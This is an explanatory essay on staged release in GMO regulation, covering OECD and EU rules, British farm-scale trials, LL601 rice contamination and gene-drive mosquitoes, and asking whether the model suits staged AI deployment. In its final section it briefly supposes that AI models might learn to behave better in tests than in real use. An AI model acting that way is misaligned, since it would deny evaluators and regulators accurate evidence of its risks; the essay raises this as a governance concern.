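# Step-by-step release in GMO regulation as a template for staged AI deployment

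## What the GMO rules require at each step

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a living thing whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not happen through natural mating or recombination. Since the 1980s, international guidance has favoured moving such organisms gradually from the laboratory to a greenhouse, then to a small field plot, then to larger ones. Staged deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) is similar. A developer first gives a few users access to a new model, or offers it in a limited form, then widens access, using what it learns along the way. Often the developer uses the model internally before giving outsiders access. How far a developer can reverse a release depends on the form of access. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor use, restrict it or switch the model off. If the developer publishes the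 model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a copy can run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Seed that has spread beyond its field is similarly hard to recall. Tests in confinement may also be a poor guide to how either a GMO or an AI model behaves after release. Because of these similarities, the GMO rules might guide AI releases, though how far they apply is an open question.

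### The OECD's sequence of 1986

In 1983 a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set up a Group of National Experts on the safety of recombinant DNA organisms, which contain DNA that researchers have cut and rejoined in the laboratory. The group's work led to a 1986 report, *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations*, soon nicknamed the "Blue Book". Bergmans (2006), in *Basic framework for risk assessment for transgenic plants developed by the OECD*, credits the report with coining the terms "case-by-case" and "step-by-step".

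The OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted a Recommendation based on the report. It asked member countries to have organisms for farming or environmental use developed in a fixed order, from the laboratory to the growth chamber and greenhouse, then to limited field testing, and finally to large-scale field testing. The Council treated fields differently from factories because industry had many years of experience containing dangerous microbes, and most industrial uses would involve low-risk organisms. Methods for assessing risk in agriculture and the environment were less developed, so the Council wanted assessors to start from the large body of data on conventionally bred organisms. It expected assessment at each step of research to keep the remaining risk small.

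The sequence relies on each stage giving some indication of how the plant will behave at the next. Growth and seed set in a greenhouse help predict behavior on a small plot, and results from the small plot help predict behavior on a large one. These predictions are always incomplete, because each stage exposes the plant to conditions the previous one kept out, such as wind, insects, wild relatives or a bad winter. The Council evidently did not consider the matter settled, since it also called for more research on predicting and monitoring the outcomes of releases.

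Case-by-case assessment accompanied the step-by-step sequence. It meant reviewing each organism and proposed release for its own risks. The Council wanted this review to be independent and to come before any use in agriculture or the environment. A footnote let countries exclude whole classes of proposals, so an authority did not have to review every one.

The Recommendation was not binding. It recommended the sequence only "where appropriate", and the sequence ended at large-scale field tests, with no step for sale. The Council found "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on recombinant DNA organisms, thought general international guidelines for their use in the environment premature, and warned governments against placing undue burdens on the technology. The OECD moved on to large-scale and commercial use only after it had dealt with field trials. Its later guidance on risk assessment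 still builds on the 1986 concepts.

### How the European Union turned the principle into law

The European Union passed a directive on GMO releases in 1990 and later replaced it with *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). Recital 24 states the step-by-step principle: "the containment of GMOs is reduced and the scale of release increased gradually". The next step can be taken only if evaluation of the earlier steps' effects on human health and the environment supports it.

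A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but the binding rules are in the articles. Article 4 allows releases and sales only under the Directive's two procedures, Part B for trials and Part C for marketing. Under Articles 6 and 19, both trials and marketing require written consent from the competent authority, the national body that handles GMO releases. The developer must report the results of a trial (Article 10) and include trial results in its application for marketing (Article 13). Each consent is a step decision, in which a public body decides whether a product may move to the next, less confined stage.

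Under recital 25, no GMO should be considered for marketing without satisfactory field testing in the ecosystems that its use could affect, but no article repeats this as a flat prohibition. Article 13 requires data from research releases and lets the applicant include results from outside the EU, so the authority must judge whether a trial on the Canadian prairie is adequate evidence for a field in Poland.

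### One crop through the procedure

Suppose a company gives flax a gene from an unrelated species to protect it against a fungal disease, and wants to sell the seed to farmers who grow flax for linen.

The work begins as contained use, behind physical or biological barriers. The 2001 Directive barely covers this stage because it regulates deliberate release, which means intentionally introducing a GMO into the environment without specific containment measures. Directive 2009/41/EC governs contained use, but its title limits it to micro-organisms. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) also lists plant cells under it. National rules therefore largely govern a whole flax plant in a closed greenhouse, and EU law harmonises this first stage of the OECD sequence least. The 2001 Directive does cover transfers of such plants.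 If the company passes them to another laboratory, the marketing rules apply unless the recipient keeps them under stringent containment.

For a field trial, the company must notify the competent authority of the country where it wants to plant. Under Article 6 of the European Union's Directive, the notification must contain an environmental risk assessment and a technical dossier. The dossier describes the modified flax, the site and the likely interactions between the two, and sets out how the company will monitor the trial, treat waste and respond to an emergency. The authority must consult the public. Other member states receive a summary and may comment but cannot veto the trial. The authority then allows the trial or rejects the notification, and the company may not plant until it has written consent.

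Part B does not prescribe a number of trials or a sequence of plot sizes. A company that has planted a few hundred square metres needs a consent that covers ten hectares before it can plant that area, and the authority judges how much the results from the small plot establish. One notification can also cover several sites if the releases have the same purpose and fall within a defined period. The gradual increase in scale that recital 24 describes therefore depends a good deal on how authorities use their discretion.

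If the flax crosses with a wild relative during the trial more readily than the company assumed in its dossier, Article 8 requires the company to take protective measures immediately, inform the authority and revise its safety measures. The authority can change the trial's conditions, suspend the trial or end it. Afterwards, the company reports the trial's findings on risks to health and the environment, paying particular attention, where appropriate, to any product it plans to sell later. Because some field trials have failed to contain their crop, the duty to report problems matters as much as the original consent.

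Selling the seed comes under Part C, which covers placing on the market. The European Union defines this as making a product available to third parties, whether for payment or free of charge. The company applies in the country where it wants to market the flax first. The application includes the trial data and a new risk assessment, and it proposes conditions of use, a label, a monitoring plan and a period of consent. The national authority then writes an assessment report. If the report is negative, the authority rejects the application, but the company can apply in another member state. If it is positive, the European Commission, the EU's executive, circulates it, and any other national authority or the Commission can raise a reasoned objection. If there are no objections, the first authority gives consent for the whole EU.

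The parties have 105 days from the circulation of the report to settle an objection. If they fail, the first authority no longer decides the case. If an unresolved objection concerns risk, the Commission must consult a scientific committee, and the decision then moves to the EU level. A field trial needs the approval of only one country, but every other country can object to a marketing application. This is reasonable, because consent to market a product allows its sale in all of them.

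Consent to market lasts ten years at most. During that time the company has to monitor the flax and report the results, which are public. The company must act immediately on new information about risks, and the authority can propose to amend or end the consent. Article 23 allows a member state to provisionally restrict or ban the product on its own territory if new evidence gives it detailed grounds for considering the product a risk. To renew its consent, the company must apply at least nine months before expiry and submit its monitoring results, and it can keep selling until the authority decides. The rules are weaker on recall, with only a statement in Recital 45 that "means should be sought" to make it easier to control or retrieve GMOs if a severe risk appears.

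### How long the official steps take

If nobody objects and the authority needs no more information, the time limits in the 2001 text add up as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the field trial | National authority | 90 days |
| Assessment report on marketing | National authority | 90 days |
| Circulation of the report | Commission | 30 days |
| Period for objections | Other authorities and the Commission | 60 days |
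| Total | | 270 days |

The total leaves out two shorter periods. Public consultation can extend the trial decision by up to 30 days, and after the period for objections, the European Union's Directive gives the authority a further 30 days to issue the consent and inform the other states. With both, the maximum is 330 days. Time an authority spends waiting for information it has requested from the company does not count towards the limits. In a disputed case, the marketing stage alone can take 345 days: 90 for the report, 30 for its circulation, 105 for talks and 120 for the decision at EU level. The scientific committee may need up to 90 more.

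All of this is time for paperwork. The trials come on top, and no article lays down how many seasons they must last.

### Lighter procedures as experience grows

Article 7 of the Directive also lets a national authority propose a simpler trial procedure for certain types of GMO once there is enough experience of releasing them in certain ecosystems. The Commission must put the proposal to the other national authorities, the public and the relevant scientific committees, each of which has 60 days to respond. Under the simpler procedure, applicants supply less technical information, with the minimum set in the decision approving it, and one notification may cover several releases. Written consent is still compulsory. Legislators considered going further, and asked the Commission to report in 2003 on whether experience justified implicit consent, under which a trial could go ahead unless the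 authority objected.

Article 7 applies the step-by-step idea to a class of organisms, while recital 24 applies it to a single organism. Evidence from many past releases makes the next application less demanding, but only if it concerns comparable organisms in comparable surroundings. For example, a good record with maize in Spain would not obviously help someone applying to release flax in Finland.

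### Food, feed and later amendments

The flax would take a different path if the company also wanted to sell its seed for food or animal feed. An overview of EU release law, biosafety.be's *EU regulatory framework*, separates GMOs for food, feed and medicine from the Directive's general route. Food and feed fall under Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003, which has a centralised procedure. The European Food Safety Authority gives an opinion on the application, and the Commission decides on the authorisation. Environmental risks must still be assessed, because Article 12 of the Directive allows another law to take over only if it requires an equivalent environmental risk assessment. Field trials stay under Part B.

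Legislators have also amended the Directive since 2001, and the current consolidated version dates from March 2021. The system of notification, written consent and ten-year limits remains, and the European Union's 2026 regulation builds on it. An amendment now lets member states restrict or prohibit GMO cultivation on their own territory, so EU-wide consent no longer guarantees that farmers in every member state can plant the flax.

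### The exemption for new genomic techniques

The largest change is the 2026 regulation, which covers plants made by two methods. Targeted mutagenesis alters DNA at chosen places in the genome, and cisgenesis inserts genetic material that conventional breeders could also have used. The imagined flax stays under the old law because its added gene comes from an unrelated species. If the company had instead achieved the same resistance by editing a few letters of the flax's own DNA, the plant might fall into category 1, which is for plants that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding. The European Union exempts these plants from its GMO rules altogether.

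The criteria are mostly numerical. With targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the single letters of DNA, while a deletion may be any length. Any one protein-coding sequence may contain at most three such changes. Across both methods, a plant may have at most 20 changes for each single set of chromosomes. Two intended traits disqualify a plant however small the edit: herbicide tolerance, which can lead to resistant weeds or more spraying, and production of a known insecticidal substance, which can harm pollinators.

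Category 1 departs from the logic of recital 24. The company obtains the status before its first field trial in the EU because, as recital 23 of the European Union's regulation explains, the criteria use only data that exist before any trial. A national authority has 30 working days to report on whether the plant qualifies. Other states and the Commission then have 20 days to object, and if nobody does, the authority decides within another 10 working days. That decision also covers marketing, so no further GMO step follows. Ordinary seed and food law still applies, seed must carry the label "NGT-1", and organic farmers may not use the plants. The legislators argue that a plant equivalent to a conventional one carries comparable risks, so staged trials under GMO law would add little. The case for the exemption therefore depends on that equivalence, but a count of altered nucleotides measures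 how much of the DNA has changed, not how the plant will behave in a field.

Other plants made with the two methods belong to category 2 and still need consent or authorisation at each stage, with a dossier that varies with the risk. The applicant can omit the monitoring plan if it shows, partly with evidence from earlier releases, that none is necessary. After the first renewal, a consent normally has no end date.

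According to the European Commission, these rules, set out in Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, entered into force on 16 July 2026 but apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the existing GMO rules cover these plants too. In September 2026, GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GMOs, reported in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that Slovakia had challenged the regulation before the EU's Court of Justice and that German organic breeders had challenged it before the EU's General Court. Such actions do not by themselves suspend a law.

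## What the steps caught and missed in three GMO cases

The step-by-step principle assumes that each stage helps predict the next and that a stage can end without lasting damage if the results are bad. In Britain, very large trials revealed a harm that smaller ones had not. In the United States, an experimental rice turned up in commercial supplies years after its field trials had ended. Mosquitoes engineered to spread a trait through a wild population pose a harder problem, because the trait might spread beyond even a small outdoor trial.

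### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

In the late 1990s, seed companies wanted to sell British farmers beet, maize and oilseed rape that tolerated a broad-spectrum weedkiller, either glyphosate or glufosinate. Farmers can spray such a crop late in the season, when the weeds are large, without killing the crop. Several of these varieties had already cleared most regulatory hurdles, according to *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, and the maize had an EU marketing consent. But English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, was concerned that better weed control could remove the plants that farmland birds and insects live on. The government agreed in 1998 to test this on working farms, according to Hansard (2004), the record of debates in Parliament. The trials were an extra step, since the maize had obtained its consent without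 them.

The researchers divided each field in two and randomly chose which half would get the GM variety. Commercial farmers managed both halves as if growing the crop for sale. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning* reports a total of 266 fields. The team counted weeds, seeds in the soil and invertebrates at fixed points along lines that ran 32 metres into the crop from the field edge. They collected some of the insects with a suction sampler. Farmers sowed the spring crops from 2000 to 2002, and the results came out in October 2003. The results for winter oilseed rape came later, and Farmers Weekly's *Final GM crop trial shows wildlife gap* gives the main figures.

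| Crop | Fields | GM half compared with conventional half |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Fewer weeds, bees and butterflies |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Fewer weeds and butterflies |
| Maize | 68 | More weeds |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Half as many bees, two-thirds as many butterflies, three times as many grass weeds |

In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire attributes the differences in the spring crops to the timing and strength of the herbicides. Farmers growing conventional beet and rape spray mostly around sowing. This kills the first flush of weeds, but later seedlings survive under the crop and set seed. The GM regime killed those later seedlings too. Maize showed the opposite result because the conventional herbicides, the triazines, were so effective that switching to the GM regime spared some weeds.

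Small-plot trials had not revealed this. Comparisons in Britain and abroad had found very small or negligible ecological effects from the herbicide-tolerance trait itself, and the Farm Scale Evaluations did not contradict them. The harm came from the spraying that the trait made possible, so a trial could detect it only if farmers used the herbicide as they would commercially.

The trial also needed many farms, because weed and insect numbers vary so much with weather, soil and past cropping that data from a few sites could not separate the herbicide's effect from chance. *On the rationale and interpretation of the Farm Scale Evaluations* (2003) based the standard for a large effect on major changes in twentieth-century farming, which had altered sensitive groups of wildlife by about 50% within a few years. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003), in *Design, analysis and statistical power of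 the Farm-Scale Evaluations*, calculated that about 60 fields per crop over three years would support valid conclusions. The spring trials had more than three times the replication of any of 82 comparable ecological experiments.

Even that was barely enough for many of the measurements. In *Farm Scale Evaluations of spring-sown genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, Rothery, Perry and Clark re-examined 531 published analyses and found that 40% had a better than 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference. The other 60% fell short of that standard, so they could have missed a moderate effect. With a third fewer fields, the number of analyses meeting the standard would probably have halved.

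In January 2004 the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), the government's statutory adviser on GMO releases, gave its advice on the trials, which SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004) reproduces. ACRE concluded that GM beet and spring oilseed rape would harm arable weeds, and probably the animals that depend on them, if farmers sprayed the crops as they had in the trials. It found no such harm from the maize under the spraying regime used in its trials. It expected conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops to give similar results. The step had therefore caught a problem with a farming practice, but only because some of the crops that allowed the practice were GMOs. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that both the best and the worst crop for wildlife in the trials were conventional, and that the government had far less control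 over conventional crops.

In March 2004 Beckett announced that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the beet and the rape anywhere in the EU under the tested regime. The government accepted the maize in principle, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and the companies holding the consent would have to monitor herbicide use on conventional maize and submit new evidence if they wanted to renew the consent in 2006.

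The second condition responded to a weakness in the comparison. The conventional maize had been sprayed with atrazine, a triazine that the EU was phasing out, so the GM crop had done better than maize grown with a herbicide that farmers would soon stop using. BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004) reported that Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and wanted no commercial planting until researchers had retested the maize. Beckett replied that a new analysis in *Nature* had addressed some of the committee's concerns and that the result still held. The dispute soon lost its practical importance because the company pulled out (Liability Risk and Insurance, *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out*). By mid-April, Scientists for Global Responsibility had welcomed the news, in *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004), that no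 GM crop was likely to be grown commercially in Britain for several years.

Three seasons of sowing were also too few to show slower effects. In the same debate, the Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, argued that North American farmers had needed more herbicide over time as weeds became resistant, and asked whether the British trials should have been longer. Some effects lasted beyond the trial year. Firbank (2006) notes that the soil under winter oilseed rape still held a different stock of weed seeds two years after sowing.

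A trial can also have effects after it is harvested. These trials left GM seed in the ground, where oilseed rape seed can survive for years. In mid-2003 Squire's team advised that rape sown only two years after a trial might exceed a threshold of about 1% GM plants. The government asked the farmers concerned not to sow rape that year. Squire thought the ecological risk was slight.

### LibertyLink rice 601

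In December 1998, Aventis CropScience began field trials of LibertyLink 601 (LL601) rice at a University of Puerto Rico field station. It later tested the rice in Louisiana, Mississippi, Arkansas and Texas, according to farmdoc, an agricultural information service at the University of Illinois. LL601 tolerated the herbicide glufosinate, which Aventis sold as Liberty. The company obtained US approval for two nearly identical lines, LL06 and LL62, but did not apply for LL601, which formally never got past field trials. The trials ended in 2001, and Bayer bought the business.

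In January 2006 Riceland, a farmers' cooperative that mills and sells rice, discovered traces of genetically engineered DNA. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) opened an investigation on 1 August, after Bayer reported finding its experimental rice in commercial varieties. Investigators tested 57 varieties harvested between 2002 and 2006. ISAAA's *USDA Concludes GM Rice Investigation* (2007) reports that they found LL601 in only one variety, the long-grain rice Cheniere, and its sister line LL604 in another, CL131.

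The USDA spent more than 8,500 staff hours on the case and visited over 45 locations in 11 states and Puerto Rico, according to *USDA concludes genetically engineered rice investigation*. It could not establish how the rice had got out. Pollen could have carried the gene into a neighbouring plot, or someone could have mixed up seed during harvest, storage or breeding. KREI, a South Korean institute for rural economics, reports that investigators ruled out direct pollination as the route by which LL604 entered CL131, but that some relevant records no longer existed or were unavailable. The USDA took no action against Bayer. It also found seven other cases in which someone had planted an unapproved GM crop outside the permitted period or failed to destroy it on time, according to a press report reposted in GMWatch's *Probe into tainted rice ends*.

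The damage was commercial. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that low levels of the rice in food posed no safety concern, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Update on Importer Restrictions regarding LLRICE601* (2007) records that a year of tests on imported US long-grain rice had not detected LL601 at reporting levels. Europe, Japan and others still closed their markets to US rice, according to *USDA report on biotech rice reaffirms agency's do nothing approach*, a statement by the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group. The EU alone had bought 198,000 tons, worth $67 million, in 2005. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle claims by about 11,000 US rice farmers.

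Regulators approved LL601 only after it had reached the market. In September 2006 APHIS (2006), the USDA agency that regulates GM crops, invited comments on a petition from Bayer to extend the earlier approvals to LL601 because it resembled LL06 and LL62. FoodNavigator-USA's *USDA identifies rice in latest GM contamination* (2007) reports that the agency agreed that November. It could decide quickly because it had already assessed two near-identical lines. It would have had much less evidence about a rice that made an unfamiliar protein.

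Regulators usually treat a small trial as reversible because workers can destroy the plants at the end of the season. But destroying them doesn't remove pollen that has already fertilised a neighbouring plant or a few seeds that ended up in the wrong sack. If either reaches a variety that seed growers are multiplying for sale, the contamination multiplies with it. LL601 was first detected more than four years after its last trials. The small plots had limited how much modified rice existed in 2001, but they didn't limit how much rice would be unsaleable in 2006.

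### Gene-drive mosquitoes

Unlike LL601, which seed growers spread by accident, a gene drive is designed to spread. A parent with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half its offspring, but a drive can raise that share above 90%, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). In the usual design, the drive makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome where the drive would sit. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all of the parent's eggs or sperm carry the drive.

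In a simple model, a gene drive that starts as 1% of all copies of the gene in a mosquito population reaches about 94% in ten generations. The model assumes that the mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does them no harm. Mosquitoes with two copies always pass the drive on, and those with one copy pass it on nine times in ten. If *p* is the drive's share in one generation, its share in the next is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.9. With ordinary inheritance the 0.9 becomes 0.5, and the share stays at 1%.

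Researchers want to use gene drives against malaria, either to make mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite or to reduce their numbers. The disease killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, and Africa bore 95% of the burden, according to scientist Fredros Okumu's article *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* in Think Global Health. Delaying a drive that works would therefore mean more deaths from malaria.

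The World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for testing GM mosquitoes in 2014 and revised it in 2021. It has four phases:

1. Work in the laboratory, including studies of caged populations.
2. Confined field trials, either in large outdoor cages or at an ecologically isolated site.
3. Open releases that grow in stages, with measurements of the effect on mosquitoes and eventually on disease.
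4. Surveillance after a country has adopted the technology.

In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended a phased pathway of this kind for gene drives, with a preparatory phase before the laboratory work. The Academies thought there was not enough evidence at the time to support releasing a gene-drive organism into the environment, but enough to justify laboratory research and highly controlled field trials.

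The difficult step is the one between cage trials and open release. A smaller crop plot generally leaves less pollen and seed to escape, but with a drive that can spread from a few individuals, a smaller release mostly just delays the spread. In the model above, releasing a tenth as many mosquitoes delays it by only about four generations. A small outdoor trial could therefore amount to a slow full release. Because mosquitoes cross borders, a country that tested a self-spreading drive might also be deciding for its neighbours.

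This outcome is not certain, because the released mosquitoes might all die, the drive might weaken its carriers, or wild mosquitoes might evolve a version of the target site that the enzyme cannot cut. But a regulator could hardly rely on any of these as a safety measure.

Supporters of phased testing have two replies. The first is to test a drive that limits its own spread. In a split drive, for example, the gene for the cutting enzyme sits elsewhere in the genome and is inherited normally, so it does not become more common from one generation to the next. If it burdens its carriers at all, it dies out, and the drive can then no longer copy itself. Other designs spread only above a certain frequency, so a few migrants cannot establish the drive in a neighbouring population. The second reply is to test at an isolated site, such as an island far enough offshore that few mosquitoes arrive or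 leave.

A split drive or an island trial could restore a confined outdoor step, but either would limit what researchers learn from it. A split drive that fades after a few generations cannot show how a self-sustaining drive behaves after fifty generations, when resistance has had time to evolve. An island may have fewer mosquito species and less genetic variation than the mainland, and boats can carry mosquitoes on or off it.

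By late 2026 the question was becoming practical. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government had halted the work of Target Malaria, a research consortium that had just released modified male mosquitoes without a gene drive. Scientists in Tanzania, by contrast, have built a gene-drive mosquito, and in June 2026 Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara Health Institute presented the technology at a national research conference, as allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reported. Okumu argued in August that African countries should test gene drives themselves instead of dismissing them because of rumours. That is reasonable if a country can run a test without committing itself to deployment, which self-limiting drives and isolated sites would have to make possible. In November SciDev.Net's explainer *Malaria control* still described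 gene-drive research as "nearing Africa", with open questions about who would control its risks, rules and use.

Work on GM mosquitoes more broadly is proceeding in steps. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces a trial whose findings should inform larger studies.

### What makes a step informative

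A step must keep exposure small enough to limit the harm, take place under conditions close enough to those of the next stage for the results to apply there, and leave a real possibility of stopping if the results are bad.

The first two conditions conflict. Confinement excludes things that may cause harm later, such as commercial spraying or a wild mosquito population. The British trials avoided this conflict by testing realistic farming on a limited number of half-fields, which was possible because a herbicide acts mainly where farmers spray it. This approach wouldn't work for a self-spreading gene drive, because realistic conditions would let it spread.

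Stopping a trial requires both the authority and the physical means to do so. British ministers could refuse to back a crop that companies were ready to sell, and Burkina Faso could halt a mosquito project. Neither power would have helped with LL601 rice between 2001 and 2006, when the trials were already over and nobody knew the rice had escaped.

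## How AI governance writers use the biotechnology precedent

Writers on AI governance often cite biotechnology, but rarely the rules for releasing GMOs. Some refer to the pause in recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, and others to the permits that governments require for drugs, pesticides or dangerous pathogens. A brief search found no explicit proposal to use the GMO sequence, from greenhouse to small plot to market, as a model for releasing AI, though one may exist. Those who recommend gradual release argue mostly from experience with AI or from general ideas about introducing risky technologies.

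### Gradual release without the GMO precedent

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as a method that AI developers already use, with time between stages to monitor misuse and study possible harms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends first giving a few selected customers access to the model through the developer's servers. The developer then has longer to find vulnerabilities, any harm is likely to be smaller, and withdrawing the model causes little disruption. The developer would release the weights only later, if it was confident that the model posed minimal systemic risk.

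*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) is the closest match to the step-by-step principle. Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel would rather introduce the technology gradually, monitor what happens and adjust course than try to predict the effects better, which is the usual response. He regards gradual introduction as an experiment on society that needs ethical limits.

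Van de Poel drew the limits from medical ethics, adapting the requirements of three codes for research on people, including the Nuremberg Code, into 16 conditions. Approval by a democratically legitimate body replaces individual informed consent, which would give every affected person a veto over a technology whose risks are often collective. Other conditions resemble the GMO rule more closely. Experimenters should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. They should contain risks as far as is reasonable, scale up deliberately, and remain able and willing to stop.

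Van de Poel's paper mentions GM crops only in a list of technologies that other scholars have studied as social experiments, and its conditions are looser than the EU's. Van de Poel asks experimenters to learn as they scale up but, unlike the EU, does not require a favourable finding about one step before the next begins. The conditions are also obligations that stronger moral reasons can override.

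Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, extends the approach to AI, again without appealing to GMO rules. AI systems that adapt to their surroundings may drift from what their designers intended, so designers should make that drift reversible, for instance by having the system store earlier versions of itself. Restoring an earlier version would not necessarily undo the system's effects, just as removing genetically modified plants does not recover pollen that has already spread. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* uses the 2015 framework to evaluate AI at work.

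### Asilomar and the politics of biotechnology

Writers who appeal to biotechnology in general often cite a conference held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Vermeer (2024) describes the conference's origins and outcome in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and they voluntarily halted certain experiments because they feared creating microbes that could cause cancer. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, then met at Asilomar and agreed that the research could resume under restrictions. US guidelines soon reflected those restrictions.

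Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds genetic engineering a possible model for governing AI that is easy to develop but could do great harm. In this model, researchers work out shared norms with help from trusted bodies such as the US National Academies. The model does not include step-by-step release, in which a regulator examines the results of one release before allowing a larger one.

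Vermeer thinks the 1970s moratorium worked because a fairly small group of researchers agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions. Researchers agreed less about editing human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genomes, in breach of Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. AI researchers agree even less about the risks, and many signatories of a 2023 call to pause some AI research ignored it.

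Another difficulty is that genetic engineers work with cell cultures and human subjects, which existing laws control. Vermeer recommends their norms as a model for a situation in which people might build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, so controlling hardware no longer helps. The norms would then have to work without the physical controls that supported them in genetics.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* disputes the idea that scientists at Asilomar settled the matter among themselves. In June 1976, on the evening the US National Institutes of Health announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. A local review board met twice a week that autumn, under threat of a ban if it could not agree on rules acceptable to the city council. Residents called for a biohazards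 committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The council passed an ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge still became a centre of the biotechnology industry, although having Harvard and MIT in the city must have helped.

In a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, the bioethicist Alta Charo takes a different lesson from biotechnology. She says its regulators distinguish a hazard from a risk and regulate uses of a technology, not the technology itself. This describes the EU's GMO law poorly, because that law applies based on how an organism was made. An AI regulator following Charo would look at what a system is for, while one following the EU might put every model built in a certain way through the same stages.

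Grotto's essay *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* has the title that compares the two technologies most directly. Its abstract describes a technology that promises longer lives and less poverty, that most scientists consider safe, and that some commentators fear could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. The abstract never names the technology, and the description fits both GMOs and AI. The comparison rests on their promise and the public's fear, not on a sequence of trials. A clean record in early releases may not end a dispute over AI if the confidence of most scientists did not end the one over GMOs.

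### Permits before a product reaches the market

Some writers look to regimes that resemble GMO regulation but are not part of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is about internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI. Its fifth chapter surveys safety-critical industries, including experimental aircraft, nuclear reactors and drugs, but concentrates on pathogens and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, because these come closest to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly they can spread and do harm. Rules in these industries commonly require risk evaluation, disclosure of critical safety information and limits on who inside an organisation has access.

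The GMO precedent supports overseeing AI models well before any outside release. Internal use of a model is most like contained use of a GMO. But a flax plant in a closed greenhouse has little effect on anything outside it, whereas a model in internal use may already be writing software and helping to build its successor. A developer that treats internal use as harmless could therefore be skipping the first step of staged release.

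### Four premises and their weak points

The case for releasing AI in steps rests on four premises, which the EU's GMO rules share:

1. Nobody can foresee all the harms before people use the system.
2. The developer can limit exposure at first.
3. A small release yields evidence about a larger one.
4. Someone can refuse the next step.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine a similar proposal to regulate advanced AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Consent under the EU directive fits that definition, so their doubts about approval regulation for AI also apply to a GMO-style system.

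Evidence from a small release is useful only if the larger release involves the same product. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule and can combine data from thousands of patients who took it. AI customers can retrain a model or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, and either can change its risks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is then unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. GMO regulators have a milder version of this problem. US authorities could rely on two near-identical lines when they approved LL601 rice, and the EU now exempts some edited plants partly by counting altered nucleotides. There is no accepted measure of how similar two AI models are, and critics have found the legal definitions of high-risk models both too broad and too narrow.

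Uncertainty about harms is a reason to go slowly, but it also makes the results of each step harder to interpret. Drug regulators know many of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI regulators may be unable to estimate the probabilities of harms or even to list them. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but they tend to try what they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks' stress tests similarly did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models might also learn to behave better in tests than in real use.

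A real release exposes a model to situations that testers didn't think of, but someone has to notice the harm. Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations detected the loss of weeds and insects because English Nature had suspected it and researchers counted them. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose a model gets through 10,000 independent uses without a serious incident. By a standard statistical rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious incidents is below about 3 in 10,000. If 100 million similar uses followed, the early record would be compatible with up to about 30,000 serious incidents.

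Limiting exposure is difficult when risks can spread. A drug that fails in trials usually goes unused, and few people would want to steal it, but thieves might well want the weights of an unreleased AI model, and a rival might build something similar. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run, not just before release. LL601 rice escaped from a system of small, supervised plots, and copying model weights is far easier than multiplying seed.

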